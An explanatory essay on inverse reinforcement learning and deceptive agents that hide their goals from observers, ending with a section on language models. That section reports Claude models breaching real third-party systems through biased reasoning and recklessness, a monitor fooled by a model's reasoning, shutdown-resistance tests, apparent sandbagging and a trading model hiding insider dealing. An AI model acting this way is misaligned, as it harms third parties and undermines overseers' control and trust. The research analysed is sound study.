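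Entropy can also measure secrecy in these settings. Under older definitions of *opacity*, a system is opaque if the observer cannot be certain of a secret. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that a system can meet this definition even when the observer is 99% sure. The entropy is then only 0.08 bits, which reveals the leak. The paper's method maximises the average entropy that remains after the observer has made its observations, while keeping the agent's task performance above a set level.

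An average over possible runs can hide a bad one. If half of an agent's runs reveal a yes-or-no secret completely and the other half reveal nothing, the average entropy is 0.5 bits. That may be acceptable for an agent that runs many times and can tolerate some failures, but it may not be for a convoy that makes its journey only once.

### Why the number of traces matters

A single trace protects the agent because the observer has nothing to compare it with. Someone who had watched the same convoy before would know where it went after a similar start, and could use this even without understanding why the route was deceptive. The ambiguity model is especially vulnerable because it has no randomness after training, so the agent always takes the same route if the start, real goal and list of candidates are the same.

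A deceptive agent could still partly hide its goal from an observer who has watched it before. If its first ten steps would be the same for two different goals, no observer can tell from those steps alone which goal it has, however many earlier journeys they have watched. But a route that deceives only because the observer expects efficient behaviour, such as a detour through a false goal, stops working once the observer has seen how it ends.

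The path-planning experiments can't show how much each kind of protection contributes. Masters and Sardina, Liu and colleagues, and Lewis and Miller varied the maps, the goals, the agents and how much of the path the observer had seen. They ran hundreds of trials on dozens of maps, but their algorithmic observers started each trial with no memory of the others. Masters and Sardina argue that a fixed, unsuspecting observer is reasonable for first encounters, but say that one who saw the agent repeatedly might adapt. When Cao and colleagues let the observer learn from one journey to the next, the ambiguity model's early advantage faded.

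## A deceptive agent watched repeatedly

*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) considers agents that must hide a reward from an observer who sees many traces and analyses them with IRL. Its example is forest rangers who patrol the same reserve repeatedly, so that poachers watching them can work out where the animals are. Unlike the observers in the path-planning experiments, this observer has no list of candidate rewards.

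Chirra and colleagues object that earlier methods, including the ambiguity model, optimise deception for a single trace and can reveal the reward to an observer who sees several. This is obvious in path planning, where every complete trace ends at the destination.

Their experiments don't include the ambiguity model, so they argue for this objection without measuring the leak. Cao and colleagues measured something close to it in their work on repeated path planning. Their agents made 400 journeys in a row on maps with five possible goals. The observer, a neural network trained beforehand on honest routes, guessed the goal after seeing roughly the first half of each journey. It then received the full route and the real goal and updated itself.

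By the end, the observer recognised the ambiguity model's goal early in the journey because the model kept to much the same route. An agent that adjusted its policy after every journey also became less effective at deceiving the observer, because it was always responding to an observer that had since improved. Cao and colleagues' own agent makes a second kind of adjustment every two journeys, based on how the observer has been changing. It kept the observer's probability for the real goal lower than the other agents did, but took slightly longer routes. When a pirate used the observer's guesses to chase the agents, all of them were caught more often as the observer gained experience, though this agent's capture rate rose most slowly.

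An IRL observer doesn't receive the real goal as a label. The formal definition of the problem has one real goal for all the journeys. If the experiments did too, the neural network was a fairly weak opponent, because an observer who named the previous destination would have been right every time after the first.

### Why random behaviour gives a reward away

An agent that expects an audience might try to be unpredictable. *AI Deception* describes maximising the entropy of the policy as a common way to build deceptive agents. In 2006, Praveen Paruchuri and others proposed choosing the most random policy that still earns a minimum reward:

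$$\max_\pi \; H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi[r] \ge E_{\min}.$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the discounted entropy of the agent's choices and $E_\pi[r]$ is its expected total reward. Chirra and colleagues, with Paruchuri among them, proved that this policy reveals how the true reward ranks every possible policy. The proof has four steps:

1. Replace the floor with a price $\lambda$ and maximise $H(\pi) + \lambda(E_\pi[r] - E_{\min})$. Entropy is strictly concave in the agent's visit frequencies and the floor is linear in them, so some price $\lambda^*$ gives exactly the policy that solves the original problem.
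2. Drop $E_{\min}$, which is a constant. This leaves $E_\pi[\lambda^* r] + H(\pi)$, the objective of an ordinary agent that likes both reward and randomness and has the reward $\lambda^* r$.
3. Maximum-entropy IRL finds a reward $\tilde r$ that would lead such an agent to the observed policy. The rewards $\lambda^* r$ and $\tilde r$ therefore produce the same policy.
4. Two rewards that produce the same policy in this model differ only by shaping, so $\tilde r$ and $r$ rank all policies in the same order.

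Chirra and colleagues take the last step of their argument from a theorem by Skalse and Abate. The result holds for any floor between what a completely random agent earns and the maximum. Because of shaping, it applies only to the environment in which the observer watched the agent.

In the three rooms, take an agent with rewards (0, 1, 0.5) for A, B and C that insists on at least 0.8 per step. The most random policy that earns this much goes to B 68% of the time, to C 24% and to A 8%. These frequencies are proportional to $e^{\lambda^* R}$, so the observer can compare their logarithms:

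$$\frac{\log(0.236/0.082)}{\log(0.682/0.082)} = 0.5.$$

The observer has learned that C lies exactly halfway between A and B, without knowing $\lambda^*$ or the floor. A perfectly optimal agent would have kept this hidden, but this agent randomised, so it now behaves like the noisy agent, whose mistakes an observer can count by watching long enough.

Lowering the floor only slows the observer down. An observer who knows how noisy the agent is needs about 28 choices on average to tell these rewards from (0.5, 1, 0) with odds of 99 to 1 when the floor is 0.8, and about 178 when it is 0.6. A trace contains many choices, so one trace of a few hundred steps could be enough.

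### Ten traces

Chirra and colleagues also give a bound for an observer with a limited number $n$ of traces. The randomising agent is equivalent to one that draws a policy at random before each run, with better policies more likely. The observer tries to learn this distribution, and the probability of an error greater than $\varepsilon$ is at most of the order of

$$e^{|\Pi| - n\varepsilon^2},$$

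where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies. But they define $\Pi$ as the set of all stochastic policies, which is infinite, so the bound gives no information. It becomes meaningful only for a finite set. Even then, with the roughly $10^{15}$ deterministic policies of a 5 × 5 grid, an error of 0.1 would require more than $10^{17}$ traces. The bound also rests on a result about observers who see which item was drawn each time, whereas a trace shows only part of a policy.

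In experiments, the observer used IQ-Learn, a variant of maximum-entropy IRL that works well with little data, on three kinds of problem: a small slippery grid called Frozen Lake, randomly generated environments, and a task in which a defender switches between network configurations. The researchers computed the best policy for the recovered reward and scored it under the true reward. Ten traces from the randomising agent were enough for this policy to earn almost as much as the true optimum, even when the agent's floor was very low.

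### Chasing an anti-reward

Chirra and colleagues propose an agent that shows the observer something false. It earns the required minimum of its true reward and otherwise pursues an *anti-reward* $r^-$, which is high for behaviour that an optimal agent would avoid:

$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi[r^-] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi[r] \ge E_{\min}.$$

One version of the anti-reward comes from maximising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's traces and optimal ones. It is

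$$r^-(s,a) = -\log \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi^*$ is a slightly noisy optimal policy. Another version compares visit frequencies instead. It starts from a random policy, finds a reward that separates that policy from the optimal one as clearly as possible, computes the best policy for this reward, and repeats.

The table shows how well an observer recovered the reward from the agent's exact visit frequencies, which infinitely many traces would provide. The correlation is 1 for perfect recovery. The distance ignores shaping and scale, and is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

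| Environment | Randomising: correlation | Randomising: distance | Anti-reward (KL): correlation | Anti-reward (KL): distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Four Rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
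| Network defence | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

The anti-reward agent hides its reward much better than the randomising agent in the first five rows. In the network task it reveals slightly more, although the paper describes its method as better in every environment. The randomising agent's low scores in some rows are not good evidence that randomising is safe there. The theorem covers all six environments, and exact recovery would bring the distance to about zero, so the observer's algorithm must have left much of the available information unused.

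No version of the anti-reward was best everywhere. On the random problems, the best version based on visit frequencies lowered the correlation to 0.43, while the worst left it at 0.77.

Another method, taken from differential privacy, adds noise while the agent learns its Q-function. The correlation between the reward the observer inferred and the true reward was then 0.31 on random problems, 0.09 in Four Rooms and 0.11 in Frozen Lake. With the KL anti-reward, it was 0.30, 0.03 and 0.05. These differences are small. The anti-reward method has a clearer advantage in letting the agent set its minimum reward directly, whereas adding noise affects its reward erratically.

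### What the reward floor gives away

Chirra and colleagues illustrate the KL anti-reward with a single choice between rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The anti-rewards are 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15, which is 6.15 minus twice the true reward. The anti-reward also reverses the sign of the true reward in longer problems, because $\log \pi^*$ is the true reward divided by the noise level, apart from shaping, according to the formula that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch derived for noisy agents. The agent therefore in effect tries to earn exactly the minimum.

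Many policies do that, and the anti-reward doesn't favour one over another. In the three rooms with a floor of 0.8, the agent could earn 0.8 by going to B 80% of the time and to A 20%, or by going to B 60% and to C 40%. The first policy would make an observer think that A is better than C, and the second would reveal the true order. How well the agent hides this part of its reward therefore depends on how the software breaks the tie.

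The floor also limits how misleading the agent's behaviour can be. To earn 0.8 per step, the agent has to spend at least 60% of its time in B, so B is always its most visited room. With a floor of 0.5, it could stay in C forever.

The anti-reward method usually produces a deterministic policy, which makes the agent's next move easy to predict. An observer may then be able to intercept a patrol without knowing its reward. Chirra and colleagues suggest preparing several anti-rewards and picking one of the resulting policies at random before each run. Each policy meets the floor, so the mixture does too. In their tests, the mixture protected the reward about as well as a single policy did.

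### Observers who know about the deception

Chirra and colleagues also tested two observers who know that the agent visits some places to mislead them. Each observer sorts the visited states and actions into clusters and applies IRL to only one. The first picks a cluster at random, and the second picks the one where the agent spends the most time. Both did worse than an observer using ordinary IRL. The researchers conclude that their method is robust against such observers, and that ordinary IRL is the observer's dominant strategy.

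Tests against two weak observers can't support that conclusion. One observer picks a cluster at random, which often discards the real goal, and the other picks the most visited cluster, which fails whenever the agent spends most of its time on the decoy. The researchers also tested each observer in only two of the four kinds of environment. Neither observer uses any knowledge of how the agent deceives. An observer that knew the agent's algorithm and had a short list of possible rewards could run the algorithm on each reward and see which resulting policy matched the traces. The anti-reward would then be a known planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, which is much less of a problem than an unknown one.

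An observer who knows only the floor can still avoid being misled. The loss limits in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* apply to deliberate losses as well as mistakes. Suppose the agent in the three rooms goes to B 80% of the time and to A 20%, and the observer knows that it gives up, on average, at most a fifth of the difference in value between the best room and the worst. If the worst room is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, B must be worth at least 0.75. The observer can't tell whether A or C is better, but it also doesn't wrongly conclude that A is.

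### Decoys for an IRL observer

Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, also design policies to mislead an observer using IRL. They distinguish three types of deception. *Diversionary* deception leads the observer to any false conclusion, *targeted* deception leads the observer to a particular false conclusion, and *equivocal* deception makes a real and a false goal look equally likely.

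The method shapes the visit frequencies $x(s,a)$, because the IRL algorithms in question infer rewards from averages over the traces. The policy maximises the usual reward plus one of the terms below. $x^*$ contains the honest frequencies and $x_{\text{tar}}$ those of the chosen lie. $x_{\text{real}}$ and $x_{\text{decoy}}$ are the total visits to real and decoy goals. The weight $\beta$ sets how much deception counts.

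In the experiment, five agents guard a computer network. In one set-up, one agent matters and the other four are decoys. The observer receives 500 traces of 500 steps each, infers the rewards, and attacks whichever agent seems most important. Without deception, it found the real agent in at least 99 of 100 runs. The table gives the results against a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL. The last column also covers a second set-up with a different mix of real and decoy agents.

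| Aim | Term added to the reward | $\beta$ | Real agent found, of 100 runs | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | $+\beta \sum (x - x^*)^2$ | 0.4 | 0 | 98–99% |
| Targeted | $-\beta \sum (x - x_{\text{tar}})^2$ | 0.02 | 0 | at least 99.9% |
| Equivocal | $-\beta (x_{\text{real}} - x_{\text{decoy}})^2$ | 50 | 36 | over 99.9% |

With targeted deception, the observer attacked the chosen decoy in all 100 runs. Two older IRL algorithms, apprenticeship learning and ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, also rated that decoy above the real agent. Diversionary deception was less reliable. It did not change the observer's choice at weights up to 0.3, and at 0.9 the observer still found the real agent 42 times.

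Deception sacrifices little reward here, partly because of how the problem is set up. A decoy's rewards are only 1% of a real agent's, so the decoys can behave strangely with almost no effect on the total. A ranger without decoys would have to spend real patrol time on a false trail. Kim and colleagues also prove limits on the lost reward that grow in proportion to $\beta$, but these can be very loose. For diversionary deception with two real agents, the limit at $\beta = 0.4$ guarantees only about 67% of the best possible reward, but the actual policy kept over 98%.

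Kim and colleagues give their observer 250,000 recorded steps and only five candidates to choose from, but it still picks the wrong one because it assumes that the agents are honest. They leave observers that expect deception to future work.

### Hiding from an observer who varies the conditions

So far, the observers have watched a deceptive agent in one environment. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, considers a radar whose adversary keeps changing the conditions. The adversary moves several drones, which affects how much of the radar's resources each one takes to track, and records how the radar divides its time between them. If the radar chooses one division when its resources also allowed another, it must value the first at least as highly. Each new set of conditions adds more inequalities of this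 kind. If a reward satisfies them all by a wide margin, the adversary can guess it with confidence.

The radar protects itself by shifting its responses until its true reward only just satisfies the inequalities, while giving up as little performance as possible. Krishnamurthy reports that small sacrifices in performance can mask the reward significantly. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had used the same idea to hide a radar's resource limits instead of its reward. In their 100-round simulation, the more strongly the radar masked its limits, the further it had to exceed them.

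This defence works best against an observer who picks the reward with the widest margin. If the observer keeps the whole feasible set, the true reward remains in it because it still fits the observed behaviour. Pattanayak and colleagues don't analyse an adversary who knows about the masking, but suggest doing so as a next step.

### When more traces confirm the false goal

More traces of the randomising agent in the three rooms bring the observer closer to its true rewards. But suppose the agent swaps two of its frequencies, going to A 24% of the time and to C 8%. It now earns 0.72 per step instead of 0.80, and it behaves exactly as a noisy agent with rewards (0.5, 1, 0) would. By the same calculation as before, with the answers reversed, the observer is on average 99% sure of the wrong ranking after about 28 choices, and further traces make it more confident.

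More data will therefore expose a deceptive agent if its disguise depends on the observer not having seen how a run ends, or if its true reward still affects how often it takes particular actions. If the agent's long-run behaviour matches what a false reward would produce, more data of the same kind will make the observer more confident in the false reward.

Research on Stackelberg games describes an agent that can keep up such a disguise even when conditions vary. In these games, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best response. The leader can try to learn the follower's payoffs by watching its responses. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) points out that if a follower always acts on another type's payoffs, the leader learns only the fake type. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) proves that a follower can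 always efficiently compute the false payoffs that best serve its real interests. The leader can't expose this follower by trying more strategies, because every response fits the false payoffs.

However, the observer can sometimes make the agent lose more by staying consistent. While room B is open, the agent that swaps A and C loses only 0.08 per step. If the observer locks B, the agent has to settle in A to keep up the deception, and it loses 0.5 per step compared with settling in C. If it won't accept this loss, it will go to C and reveal its ranking. But if it accepts the loss whenever it thinks someone is watching, it will look the same in every test, and only a trace recorded without its knowledge could expose the deception.

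## Language models: many samples, few incidents

An observer who wants another trace of a ranger or a convoy has to wait for the next patrol or journey. A language model produces another trace whenever someone runs it, starting from any text they choose. Researchers have used large numbers of outputs to recover the reward used to train a model. But when a model does something alarming, investigators may have to judge why from a single transcript.

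### States, actions and traces in text

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The dynamics are trivial because each new token is just added to the end of the text. A trace is a prompt followed by the model's full reply, or *completion*. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this further by treating the whole prompt as the state and the whole completion as the action, so every trace has one step.

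Either way, the policy is the language model. An observer with a copy of the model can compute the exact probability of any completion, whereas Ziebart and colleagues had to estimate their taxi drivers' habits from counts.

Both papers study a form of training based on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect people's choices between pairs of outputs, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its original version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $R(o)$ is the reward for completion $o$, the ideal result of this training for a prompt $p$ is

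$$\pi(o \mid p) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid p)\, e^{R(o)/\beta}}{Z(p)},$$

where $Z(p)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and comparing two completions of the same prompt removes $Z(p)$:

$$R(o_1) - R(o_2) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(o_1 \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_1 \mid p)} - \log\frac{\pi(o_2 \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_2 \mid p)}\right].$$

For example, if training makes a polite reply three times as likely and an insult a quarter as likely, the polite reply's reward is higher than the insult's by $\beta \log 12$, or about $2.5\beta$. This is essentially Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's formula for noisy agents, applied to a single step. An observer who had the model from before and after training could use it to calculate the reward, apart from a constant. But real training stops short of the ideal result, and an outsider often sees only a model's outputs, so both papers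 infer the reward from samples of text.

### Recovering a reward for polite text

Joselowitz and colleagues replaced the human judges with a program that scores text for toxicity, so they knew the true reward and could check the reward they inferred against it. They used the true reward to train two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, both tiny by current standards.

Their method derives from Ng and Russell's. The reward is a weighted sum of numbers that the language model computes internally for each text. The algorithm searches for weights that score non-toxic text above toxic text, and it counts violations double, as Ng and Russell did. The data were 2,000 sentences, half of them toxic, split into 1,500 for training and 500 for testing. The recovered reward classified 84.2% of sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, compared with 50%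 for guessing.

The observer received the training examples already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so it didn't have to discover that the training had been about toxicity. That makes the task close to training an ordinary toxicity filter.

Even so, the reward remained ambiguous. The algorithm passed over the data 60 times and produced a slightly different reward after each pass. For the smaller model, Joselowitz and colleagues compare eight of these rewards that classify sentences about equally well. Some mainly penalise toxic text, while others mainly reward non-toxic text. The researchers consider this variety a strength because a developer can pick the reward that suits the task. But that choice would reflect the developer's preferences and reveal nothing further about the model.

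They also used the recovered rewards to train new models. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, close to the 6.7% reached with the true reward. The result for the larger model is less informative because the true reward had lowered its probability only from 23.7% to 22.2%, which left little improvement for the recovered reward to match.

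Bou and colleagues, an overlapping group, extended the work to seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The observer sees one completion of about 20 tokens from the trained model and one from the original model for the same prompt. The prompts came from a public set of about 99,000, which allows for up to 198,000 outputs. The observer assumes that the trained model prefers its own completion, $o^+$, to the original model's, $o^-$, with probability

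$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,\theta \cdot (\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))}}.$$

Here $\phi$ contains the features of a text, $\theta$ contains the reward weights, and $\alpha$ is a fixed number that sets how consistent the preferences are. The method returns a probability distribution over all possible values of $\theta$ instead of a single best estimate. The researchers also tried it on a model trained to be helpful.

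| Training aim and model | Pairs ranked correctly | Chance that a good text outscores a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Less toxic, 1 billion parameters | 75.2% | 83% |
| Less toxic, 8 billion parameters | 77.3% | 92% |
| More helpful, 1 billion parameters | 72.5% | 70% |
| More helpful, 8 billion parameters | 72.9% | 70% |

The pairs don't isolate toxicity. Even on high-risk prompts, the original models wrote something toxic only 12–26% of the time. A reward that detected only outright toxicity would rank those pairs correctly and the rest at chance, scoring at most about 63%. The recovered reward scores higher, so it must also respond to finer differences in toxicity or to other writing habits that the training incidentally changed.

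### How much ambiguity was left

Bou and colleagues gave the observer the pairs in five rounds and tracked the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance, which reflects how widely the plausible rewards are spread. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five. They conclude that the procedure effectively eliminates the ambiguity.

That conclusion is too strong. The log-determinant adds up the narrowing of all the weights, and this model has 2,048 features. If each weight started with a variance of 1, a figure of −897 means a typical weight still has about 65% of that variance. Splitting the evidence into rounds can't reduce ambiguity by itself, because Bayes's rule gives the same answer whether the evidence arrives in one batch or five. Accuracy on pairs hardly changed, from 76.0% with one round to 75.2% with five.

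A better test was to train the original model on the recovered reward. With the reward from the first round, it learned to reply to offensive prompts with meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent, relevant text, and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. Such training pushes a model towards the outputs the reward scores highest, including ones the observer never compared. It therefore exposes errors in the reward, much as locking room B did in the three rooms.

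An observer can also use the distribution over weights to judge when not to trust the reward for a particular text. When the researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, the reward's uncertainty distinguished a text with the keywords from one without them about 87% of the time, compared with about 57% for a toxicity filter. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between this uncertainty and how unusual a text is, but their model nearly guarantees this because the reward's variance is a weighted sum of the squared features, which is itself a measure of distance from the average text.

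### Judging a motive from seven runs

In these experiments, the researchers chose the reward and then checked whether an observer could find it. After a real incident, nobody has the answer to check against. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced this problem in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. In four incidents, Claude models doing hacking exercises got into real third-party systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. One incident had four similar runs and the others had one each, making seven transcripts.

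Several explanations could account for a model's behaviour:

- It sincerely believed that everything it could reach was part of a simulation.
- It interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.
- It knew that the target was real but thought it had permission.
- It was willing to risk real harm in order to finish the task, which Anthropic calls recklessness.
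- It had a goal of its own beyond the exercise.

In July, Anthropic leaned towards the view that the models sincerely believed the internet was simulated, because they kept describing it that way in their written reasoning. In September it withdrew that judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed the information the model had received, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way in the original run. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but didn't do so during the task. When the investigators paused the transcript and asked about real-world harm, it admitted the possibility in 13% of answers.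 This rose to 27% when they described the question as a private note, which suggests that some of its answers weren't sincere.

Investigators also edited the transcripts and reran the models from just before an important decision. The table shows how often the models went ahead with the action.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Went on before the change | Went on after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | about 45% | about 45% |
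| Claude Mythos 5 | An outright statement that it was real | about 45% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A firm instruction to stay out | 69% | 0% |
| Internal research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | 94.5% | 100% |
| Internal research model | Reasoning that begins by stating that the situation is real | 94.5% | 0% |

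With the signs of reality, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't have been the main reason it continued. Anthropic concluded that this model had been both biased and reckless. Measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that it doubted its own statements, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

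In 89% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said the company was real, and in 75% it said it had permission to act. Further proof that the company was real made no difference, but signs that the model lacked permission did. Anthropic concluded that the model had acted on a careless assumption about permission. When investigators asked who had granted it permission, the model admitted every time that it had none.

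In the original transcript, the internal research model recognised a real company and stopped, but this was probably luck. In reruns from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the same considerations determined its choice each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. It did find that the model would give up when the instructions offered a way to end the task without penalty. The model took that option in every rerun, within four turns of losing its original target.

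Anthropic hasn't yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which first tried to abandon the task but couldn't because of another configuration error.

Little evidence supported a hidden goal. All seven runs stuck to the assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what each model believed and how it came to believe it, which Armstrong and Mindermann would call the planner.

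A model's written reasoning can suggest motives an investigator would not have thought of, but as of late 2026 it does not reliably explain why the model acted. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't, because the talk of a simulation in that reasoning had persuaded the monitor too.

### Five versions of a shutdown

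Changing a language model's prompt helps an observer in a similar way to varying the maze for other agents. For example, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, re-examines a test by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems. Palisade had found that some models interfere with a shutdown mechanism.

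In the test, a model works through a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. The third problem comes with a warning that the next request will shut down the machine, which would prevent the model from submitting its answers. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the next request. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

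| What the model is told | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

In many of the 93% of runs that failed in the first condition, the model did something milder than sabotage, such as submitting the answers early.

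A model that wanted to survive should resist more when it faces replacement, and should resist after finishing its work as well as before. The results instead fit a model that only wanted to finish the maths, which should do neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and with none in 500 it is below about 0.6%.

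These limits apply only to the exact wording. Palisade tried its own clearer instructions and still saw some resistance, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda confirmed that Palisade's instructions worked less well than their own. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and reports that the rate of resistance depends on how strong and clear the instruction is and where in the prompt it appears.

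The researchers say their results do not rule out a mild preference for survival. One commenter went further, arguing that an explicit instruction may outweigh a model's reasons for avoiding shutdown without removing them. Nanda replied that wanting to finish the current task is enough to explain the results, so the test is no longer evidence of a more general drive.

Both can be right. A model that cares a lot about instructions and a little about survival would comply in the last three conditions, and so would a model that doesn't care about survival at all. Even in the final condition, the model has an explicit instruction to shut down. To tell the two models apart, an observer would need a situation where the work is finished and nobody has said whether the machine should stay on.

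### What a rerun can miss

A rerun from the middle of a transcript includes everything the model has already done, which can influence its next action. In Anthropic's reruns, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three turns came in between. Some of the misbehaviour in such reruns may therefore come from the model continuing what it was doing in the original run. When reruns last several turns, another model also has to invent the outside world's replies, which may differ from what the real systems would have sent.

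Starting again from the beginning avoids the momentum, but the model may recognise that the rerun is simulated. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its rules and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. In every harmful run, the model had said the situation was in some way fake. This time it was right, so the result doesn't show what the same model would do to a real target.

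The shutdown test has the same weakness. Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of its non-compliant runs in the first condition, and in 89% in the second, where it had advance notice that such a message might come. Runs like these are weak evidence of what the model would do if someone really wanted to turn it off.

Changing a prompt can also alter more than the experimenter intends. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, 2026) examines models that appear to fail an arithmetic test on purpose. The model reads that if it scores above 50%, it will undergo "unlearning" and will not be deployed. DeepSeek's R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it had misunderstood the request, taking the testers' wish to see whether it could be deployed to mean that they wanted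 a low score. With two revised prompts, the rate fell to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to R1's normal error rate. For o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero.

Kroiz and Singh attribute the original behaviour entirely to confusion. But their revisions also lengthened the document and either marked the consequences as a note for developers or moved them into a change log at the bottom, so a model that cared about avoiding unlearning might have paid less attention to the threat. The revisions may therefore have weakened a motive as well as cleared up a misunderstanding. o3's case is even harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's full reasoning.

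Sometimes several motives operate at once. In a companion study of what they call model forensics, Singh and Kroiz asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to improve an email to investors. The company's files show that its main client uses the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling details, the rate fell to 35%. Other single changes, such as removing the legal concerns, lowered the original rate by at most about 10 percentage points. Removing several kinds of concern together lowered it to about 3%.

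Changing the recipient revealed a motive that could easily be missed in the original transcript. The model disclosed the problem to the company's board in 88% of runs but to a regulator in only 23%, a reporter in 29% and landlords in 11%. Someone concerned purely with human rights would presumably tell the regulator, so the pattern suggests that who stood to lose money also influenced the model. The effects of different changes also depended on one another. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once the researchers had removed several other concerns. Testing one change at a time would therefore have made the country seem irrelevant.

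### Water bird

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But she may have been naming two separate things in front of her. Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were prompting the signs without realising it.

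*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on scheming by AI systems, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, is repeating the mistakes of that period. The paper objects that much of the evidence consists of striking examples, often without a comparison condition or an estimate of how often the behaviour would occur by chance. One famous story is that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him about being blind so that he would solve a visual puzzle for it. A researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model.

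The more material people search, the more likely they are to find a misleading example. Suppose an innocent mistake looks like scheming once in 10,000 transcripts. At that rate, Anthropic's first search for incidents, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, would turn up about 14 such mistakes. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from UK AISI, where Summerfield and colleagues work, describes a similar criticism of deliberate searches for bad behaviour. According to this criticism, the searches leave unclear how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and what they find often has a benign explanation.

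The usual reply is that one clear case proves that something can happen. In one experiment, a model managing an imaginary stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers said that they were not estimating how likely this was in practice and wanted to "treat this as an existence proof". Their reasoning is logically sound, because a single example refutes the claim that a model never does something. For a dangerous action, that may be reason enough to take precautions. Anthropic didn't need to determine Mythos 5's motives to know that the model had acted against real systems.

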